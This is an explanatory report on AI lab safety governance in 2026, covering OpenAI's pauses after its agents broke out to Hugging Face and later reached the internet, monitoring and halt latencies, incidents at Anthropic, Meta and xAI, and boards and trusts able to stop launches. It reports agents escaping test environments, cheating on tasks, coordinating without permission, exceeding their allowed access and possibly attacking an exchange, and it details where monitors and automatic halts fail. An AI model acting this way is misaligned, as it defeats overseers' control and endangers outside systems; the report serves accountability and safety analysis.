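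OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and said in August that it was still reviewing how staff had handled them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report doesn't explain employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair, because readers can't judge a decision without knowing the reason for it. The company can explain that reasoning and still protect junior staff by describing their roles instead of naming them.

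METR also didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's partial explanation is that models that learned to cooperate on shared tasks also did so on tasks they were meant to do alone, but no outsider has tested this. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The limits are serious, but OpenAI invited METR back twice and gave it more data when it asked. Without METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents did.

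### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now have responsibility for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) explains in a later correction to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI says that these leaders, and the one for AI self-improvement, report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides still disagree about whether this arrangement amounts to a Preparedness team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin admits that it was a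 mistake to publish the article without first asking OpenAI for comment.

The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, also changed jobs. He had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness and would now study AI that improves itself, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report. OpenAI had already dissolved two other teams concerned with long-term risks, the superalignment team and the team for artificial general intelligence readiness.

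Several senior people left OpenAI altogether. Axios named Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Their reasons are mostly unknown, so it would be wrong to assume that all four left in protest. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, was among the critics who told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of eye-catching products. He later joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had made much the same criticism when he resigned.

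Dispersing a safety team can have advantages. A biologist who works beside the people building a biology model hears about problems sooner and can fix some before a formal review. Specialists may also judge their own subject better than a small central team could.

The main risk is that nobody will be responsible for problems that span several areas. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking, but also agents that coordinated without permission and ignored the limits of their tasks. The three areas in OpenAI's statement are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, so it is not obvious which leader would have had to investigate the message board. OpenAI still has its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence across all areas but depends on others to notice and collect it.

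Assessors could also become less independent, because one who reports to a product's manager has more to lose by delaying the product than one who reports to a head of safety. OpenAI's statement partly addresses this concern if Jain both receives the assessors' reports and controls their pay and promotion.

According to the Financial Times' dates, the team still existed when staff missed the warnings in May, June and early July, so its break-up cannot have caused that failure. The break-up could make a similar failure more likely, because warnings would have to pass between more groups. OpenAI could largely resolve this concern by naming the person who must combine the separate assessments before each major decision, and by publishing whether that person can delay a launch over the objections of the product's managers.

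### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Other companies have had related failures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Readers can't use such counts to rank the companies, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

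Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests. Axios reported that they had not technically escaped, because the company had accidentally given them internet access they were not supposed to have at that stage. So the people setting up the test failed to apply an existing rule. An automatic check that blocks a test from starting with the wrong network settings might have prevented this, but a better reporting line would not have. The Decoder, citing METR, also mentions Anthropic incidents in which agents did escape their test environments to cheat on tasks, so accidental access does not explain every incident.

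In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an internal AI agent had posted technical advice on a staff forum without the approval of the engineer who had consulted it. The advice was wrong. An employee followed it, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and that the employee knew the advice came from a bot and should have checked it. That may be true, but if one person can expose so much data by following one bad answer, the company also needs a second check on changes to access.

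The failure at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was almost purely one of governance. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review of such changes. The person broke the rule deliberately, and the model roughly followed its new instructions. Users noticed the problem before xAI announced anything.

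It was also the second such change in three months. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Whatever xAI changed after that did not prevent one person from altering the public chatbot's instructions in May. xAI then promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Publication is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check, as long as the published instructions are the ones Grok is using.

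## Pausing a training programme and deciding when to resume

An investigation can take weeks, but a lab has to decide within minutes or hours what to stop in the meantime. A training programme includes several activities that can run separately. The model attempts tasks, engineers adjust its weights according to the results, testers examine it, and other staff may already be using an earlier version. Inference, which means running a model to produce output, is the urgent part because a model can act only while it is running.

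After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first halted inference for its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could safely restart.

### What a pause order has to settle

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model discussed earlier, gets out of its test environment. If the lab only orders staff to "pause training", testers could keep running Heron with the same tools, and it could get out again. The order should name each activity that stops, including tests, staff use and work on other models from the same family.

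Some work has to continue during a pause, since engineers can't confirm a repair without running something. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to more secure environments before other research, and used smaller training runs to check its safeguards. But a lab can describe almost any experiment as safety research, because most experiments teach it something about how the model behaves. The pause order should name the exempt jobs and apply the new restrictions to them too.

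Stopping should be easier than restarting. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research staff who answer a serious alert to pause the activity themselves. Pausing a whole programme needs someone more senior, and OpenAI's August announcement of such a pause doesn't name the person who ordered it. For Heron, anyone on call could stop a run, but the head of security and a reviewer with no stake in the schedule would both have to agree to restart it.

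The condition for restarting must be one the lab could fail to meet. A date doesn't qualify, because it arrives whatever the engineers find. A promise to test the repair doesn't qualify either, because the lab could keep it even if the repair failed the test. Heron's makers could require that skilled attackers spend 500 hours without finding a way out, and that 100 halts ordered by staff at random times all work. If all 100 worked, the lab could be about 95% confident that the halt fails less than 3% of the time, by the rule of thumb used earlier for rare failures.

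Anthropic also paused some training that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. This requirement gives the people who most want to restart a reason to finish the repairs, but also a reason to declare them finished too early, so somebody else should check the repairs.

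### OpenAI's two pauses

| | Summer pause, announced 18 August | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, then signs that Astra might have Critical hacking ability | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for some work | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools |
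| Cost | Delays, engineering work and extra monitoring | Eleven days, and a fresh start for the model involved |
| Condition for restarting | New security requirements for each job, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | A confirmed repair and more attacks by testers |
| What happened next | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and another model reached the internet 17 days later | OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training and built a faster way to halt jobs |

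The summer pause was apparently over by the time OpenAI announced it. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the pause to late July, before OpenAI's finding about Astra on 7 August. If that date is right, the break-in must have been the original trigger. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

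Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. But for some researchers the interruption lasted longer than two weeks. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra or hacking were still held up by the new security requirements, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and whatever OpenAI lost by finishing models later.

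The security condition was fairly concrete, because each job had to move to an environment better isolated from the internet and other systems. The condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but didn't say how much or from which tests.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating sent queries to a public chatbot while working on a research question, although it had no permission to use the internet. The incident was much smaller than the break-in, but it was the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls in August. Kahn concluded, with good reason, that the August measures were insufficient.

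OpenAI announced the new pause on 25 September. It promised to restart only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, in which skilled testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. OpenAI didn't say what the testers would have to find for the pause to continue.

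OpenAI also had to work out how many faults it needed to repair. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this. Fixing one gap would be weak grounds for restarting if the agent had used another.

OpenAI's strictest decision was to abandon the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model will not resume training and that OpenAI planned a new run with more work on alignment. In July, the company had at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. In September, it closed the gap the model had exploited and also gave up the model.

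OpenAI dates the end of the pause to 1 October. On 23 October it said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If that was the first public notice, outsiders learned of the restart about three weeks afterwards and could not question the evidence for it beforehand.

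### From a warning to a stopped model

Under OpenAI's August rules, monitoring had up to 30 minutes to produce an alert after picking up something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

On 20 September the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run, but it failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

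OpenAI has since built a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

| Delay | August rules | 20 September | With the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the monitor's first sign to an alert | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 30 minutes, if the August target still applies |
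| From the alert to a decision | Up to 30 minutes | 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert | Up to 30 minutes, unless the halt is automatic |
| From the decision to a halt | No stated limit | Most of the remaining two and a half hours, if staff relied on the automatic shutdown | Up to 35 seconds |
| Total | An hour, plus the time to halt | About 2 hours 48 minutes | Up to 1 hour and 35 seconds |

The new system removes most of the last delay, the one that went wrong in September. If the person who acknowledged that alert had ordered a halt immediately and the system had worked, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes.

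Staff still need time to notice a problem and decide what to do. If they took the full hour that the August rules allow, the 35-second halt would be about 1% of the total time. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions in an hour but only seven in 35 seconds, so OpenAI now has much more to gain from faster alerts and decisions than from a faster halt.

The first 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system detects something, which may be long after the model began to misbehave. If the system misses the behaviour altogether, the fast halt never happens.

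In clear cases, a lab can stop training automatically instead of waiting for a human decision. In November OpenAI said it would automatically stop a training job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). This is practical because internet access is banned, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish legitimate connections from illegitimate ones. Automatic halts are less suited to ambiguous signs, such as an odd passage in a model's reasoning, because they would interrupt a lot of harmless work and researchers would soon want to turn them off.

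The halt that failed in September was also automatic. OpenAI built Control Room to stop models' output if the system itself goes down. That is the right default, but staff should still confirm that a halt has worked, because in September the person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had already ended the run. Even a halt that works can't recall messages that a model has already sent.

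### What the 20% estimate covers

OpenAI's 20% estimate applies only to the inference it monitors, so the company's whole computing bill doesn't rise by a fifth.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning in full. OpenAI reports that the cost varies substantially between jobs, presumably partly because some jobs send more cases to the investigators.

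Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 of them for inference that it decides to monitor. Monitoring needs another 8 units, so the lab's total requirement rises by 8%. If the lab can't get more chips and doesn't take any from other work, the monitored inference that used to take ten weeks takes twelve.

Those two extra weeks are as long as the summer pause, and they recur every ten weeks. Over a year, monitoring could delay OpenAI more than the pause did, although the company can reduce the delay by buying chips. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a spokesperson told The Register customers would not pay for the monitoring directly. OpenAI therefore has a continuing reason to monitor less, so it matters whether anyone outside the company can see how much it monitors.

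### A cost for safety or a brief repair

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the summer pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. Axios reported her argument that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

By that standard, OpenAI probably didn't give itself enough time in the summer, since a model reached the internet again in September. The September pause is better evidence for Toner's view. OpenAI stopped more of its work over a less harmful incident, less than three weeks after launching a flagship model, and abandoned a model it had already paid to train. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have announced a repair and carried on.

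The less favourable reading is that OpenAI made some repairs and rejoined the race where it had left off. It released Astra about two weeks after announcing the summer pause. Three days after the release, Pachocki published his essay calling for slowdowns. Mink notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown* that the essay gives no numerical trigger for a pause and no duration.

Short pauses also delay progress by less than their length, as Lifland estimated for Anthropic's postponed training run. OpenAI's September pause probably delayed progress more per day, since its researchers also lost the use of the company's best models.

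OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the effort legitimate but argued that even more researchers would have left without it. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify alignment internally. The pauses may therefore become shorter if staff stop threatening to leave or a rival pulls ahead, though this doesn't make them insincere.

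Both readings are partly right, because OpenAI made a real sacrifice by pausing and the race continued. Each time, OpenAI was able to restart most of the work within about two weeks, so the pauses are weak evidence of what it would do if a repair took a year.

The largest planned run is a harder test, because OpenAI made it conditional on evidence of alignment as well as better security. Engineers can usually estimate when they will finish rebuilding a network, but nobody can promise that a model will behave well by a certain date. If OpenAI published the evidence it relied on to start the run, outsiders could judge whether the company had waited for enough evidence of alignment or only long enough to appear careful.

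### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing

Four days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, broad misalignment that has gone undetected. It also lists ways this could be wrong, for example if the models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

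METR later reviewed the report's section on automated AI research, with access to a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that it didn't need to stop at the time, but is less reassuring about whether Anthropic would notice when it did need to. The review appeared in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

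The contrast between the two companies was also smaller than it looked in August, when people comparing them didn't know that both had found a reason to stop some work. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July. The pause doesn't contradict the report, since a lab can consider its models safe enough overall and still stop some training to fix its test environments.

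In June, Anthropic had given a broader reason for not pausing alone. Quartz (2026) summarises its view that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that is needed. A credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance.

Like the replacement argument, this has little force against a two-week repair, and Anthropic's own conduct that summer suggests that it saw the difference.

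In November Amodei still opposed a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The passage gives no test for this, so the promise depends on Anthropic changing its mind, much as OpenAI's September promise depended on OpenAI feeling confident.

Anthropic did announce a narrower measure. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This costs Anthropic sales but doesn't by itself stop its staff from using those models. Only the separate 14-day waiting period limits the models' use in research on more capable ones.

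## Boards, trusts and safety committees that can stop a launch

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own pauses in 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether either company would have stopped if its chief executive had objected. In an ordinary company, the board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days.

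### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. Investors had no vote. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

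Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

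The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

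The review separates trust from safety too sharply. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the directors had a safety problem whether or not they objected to any particular model, because they could not supervise processes they were misinformed about.

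The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but not the power to make the dismissal last. It couldn't make the staff work for anyone else, or make Microsoft keep supporting the company. It also gave employees little reason to take its side, because it refused to explain itself. If they had left, Microsoft would have gained most of OpenAI's expertise without the nonprofit's control, so the directors could have kept Altman out and still lost all influence over the technology.

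Dismissing a chief executive is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. A board may find it easier to use a narrower power to delay a launch, since few engineers would resign over a six-week delay to one model.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's business are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company materially affects.

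When someone offers to buy a public benefit corporation, its directors can consider the public interest as well as the price. The law professor Stavros Gadinis shows the difference this can make with the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even directors who distrusted Musk would have had a duty to accept, he says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

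This protects directors who choose safety but does little to compel those who don't. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are registered, directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a balance that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so people harmed by a model can't use this duty. The shareholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million was about 22,500 Anthropic shares.

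Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest but don't have to answer to the public, so the company added a trust. OpenAI relies on a foundation instead.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

When OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation, whose board chooses its own members, can appoint and remove every director of the business. A shareholder with a 26% stake wouldn't normally have that much control.

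The agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Executives therefore can't overcome the committee's objection just by showing that they followed the Preparedness Framework. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further commitment that the company's directors will consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than directors' ordinary duty, which lets them trade some safety for profit.

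The committee's independence is less certain. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

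The committee also depends on others for information. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The May 2026 warning about the message board never reached the leaders who later needed it, so they could not have passed it on to the committee in their briefings.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. It now elects four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

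Anthropic's seven founders control the other three seats. The company completed its initial public offering (IPO) on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its new charter gives the founders one jointly held special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Any four of them can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If a majority can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days.

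The trust does not fully control its board majority. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's appointment, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of employees. The trust can therefore fill three seats on its own and the founders can fill three. Employees may decide who gets the seventh, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive.

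A vacancy weakened the trust further. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter in force before the IPO, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the LessWrong user loops (2026). If the trust's three remaining directors had opposed the other three, Amodei's side would have won. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

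People have long disagreed about whether shareholders could override the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that they apparently could, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic has since included the trust agreement in its IPO documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This means the people whose work the trust is supposed to keep safe can override it. Outside investors can't, since their shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote.

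Outside investors can't easily defend the trust either. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), to enforce the trust agreement in court they must have held at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. At the offer price, a holding that large would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

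The trust has little direct say over launches. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing expressly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. The trust receives advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It must approve a few risk reports, but otherwise its influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

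### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Google DeepMind still belongs to Alphabet, a conventional company, and the lab's leaders answer to Alphabet's chief executive. Shareholders elect Alphabet's board, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

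Alphabet's directors can delay a dangerous model. Courts rarely second-guess a board that gives up some profit now to avoid lawsuits and lost customers later. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so it can afford a delay more easily than a company that sells little except AI. Shareholders can even sue directors who make no real effort to monitor a risk central to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people.

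That duty exists to protect the company, so harm to people outside it counts only to the extent that it eventually harms Alphabet. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The foundation, whose board chooses its own members | The trust for four seats, with a check on one; in practice the founders for three | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin |
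| Who can remove them | The foundation | The trust for its four, with the same check on one; in practice the founders for the rest | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Who sees safety evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, executives and the foundation's safety committee | Executives, who inform the board and the trust | Internal councils and executives |
| Who can halt a launch | The chief executive or the safety committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | Executives and internal councils, or Alphabet's board |
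| Who can enforce the public purpose | The foundation, two attorneys general and large shareholders | Shareholders with $2 million of stock; for the trust agreement, the trustees, the company, the founders and very large shareholders | Nobody, because Alphabet has no legal public purpose |

### An objection one week before launch

Suppose the makers of Heron, the hypothetical model, have promised customers a new version by next Friday. Safety staff find a trick that gets past its hacking filter in 3 of 20 attempts, and they want six weeks to fix the filter. The chief executive replies that only experts could use the trick and that rivals' models are no safer. A delay would cost $400 million in sales.

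Under OpenAI's arrangements, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend delaying Heron and the chief executive could reject the recommendation. The foundation's committee can then halt the launch without proving that Heron has failed any test, and a week is long enough for it to meet. But if the leaders' briefing mentions only "a minor filter issue", the committee has no reason to act. If the committee orders a halt and the chief executive ignores the order, the foundation can replace the company's directors with people who will dismiss him. That would repeat the fight of 2023, though this time the directors could give staff a specific reason for the dismissal.

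Under Anthropic's arrangements, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to launch. If they approve the launch, they tell the board and the trust. The board can overrule them, as any board can, but Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board. If the trust has filled all its board seats, the four directors it chose can outvote the other three. The trustees can't halt the launch themselves, and they would probably need more than a week to change the board.

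If the risk report relies heavily on the chief executive's remark about rivals, Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust. His most convenient argument would therefore trigger the strongest check, which gives him a reason to leave that argument out of the report and write instead that the trick is too difficult for most attackers.

OpenAI's structure is more likely to stop this launch, because a particular committee has the express power to do it. Anthropic's is probably better suited to countering a slow decline in standards, because the trustees would have months to choose stricter directors. The trustees also have no shares to protect, whereas the OpenAI foundation's charitable budget depends heavily on the company's value. Under either structure, the safety staff could lose simply because nobody outside management hears from them in time.

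### Design choices and what they cost

Independent directors can refuse a launch without risking their careers, but they work part-time and know much less about the models than the executives do. Under Nasdaq rules, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and isn't required to have a majority of independent directors, so in practice the trust has to supply that independence.

A board committee responsible for safety gives people somewhere to take objections to a launch. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025, only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee. Those scores predate Anthropic's filing, which describes a board committee for safety and risk. Companies without such a committee can easily set one up, but one that meets four times a year won't help much when a launch is days away.

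A safety officer can act faster. The officer needs to be able to meet the board without the chief executive, and only the board should be able to dismiss the officer or cut the officer's pay. The median company scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. In 2024 Anthropic gave its version of the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders. Kaplan is too senior to ignore, but each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. An outsider would have less to lose from a delay but would find it harder to learn what was going on.

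Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules, and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. An auditor might have caught the wrong network settings at Anthropic, because they broke an existing rule. But an auditor who only compared practice with policy would not have objected to the unmonitored tests at OpenAI, because no rule required monitoring them. Audits take up engineers' time, and few auditors understand frontier training.

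Staff need a way to reach the board when their managers won't pass on a warning. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects staff who assess serious AI risks when they report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their directors every quarter. A quarterly summary is too slow when a launch is a week away, so urgent reports should go straight to the safety committee. Some reports will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, and somebody has to sort through them without dismissing the serious ones.

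A lab can easily stop paying bonuses for meeting launch dates, but shares are a bigger problem. An engineer who owns $5 million of stock loses $200,000 on paper if a delay cuts the price by 4%. The lab could pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares, but it would then struggle to recruit people when rivals offer shares that may multiply in value.

The company as a whole has the same problem. Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to model how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. Anthropic's contractual commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $70.7 billion, or about $17 billion per 90 days, which is roughly its revenue for the whole third quarter. The company could pay for a delay, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and its older models would still bring in money,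 but investors who expect rapid growth might still punish it.

Investors can influence a lab without voting rights, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it had no vote on OpenAI's board. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, almost entirely without votes, but they also supply much of its computing power. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, and that there is no evidence they have used these rights to pressure Anthropic. A board that wants to be able to halt a launch should know beforehand which contracts a delay would breach.

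Rules that are hard to amend stop a company from dropping a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI made its promises about the safety committee to attorneys general, so it can't quietly abandon them. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy. But a company that can't change its rules also can't fix bad ones, and tests for dangerous abilities go out of date within months. It makes sense to protect the power to halt a launch with rules that are very hard to change, and to let staff update the tests as needed.

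### When the board is wrong

A board or safety committee that can stop a launch may also block launches that should go ahead. It gets the blame if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone notices the software flaws that remain when it withholds a model that could have helped fix them. Even a board with the authority to act, and perhaps good reasons, can act badly. OpenAI's directors handled their dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 so poorly that most of them lost their seats and he returned in a stronger position.

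They may also lack expertise. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was an original trustee but left in 2024. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank through a financial crisis may be good at judging who will stay firm under pressure. But the trustees would need technical help to decide whether a risk report is sound.

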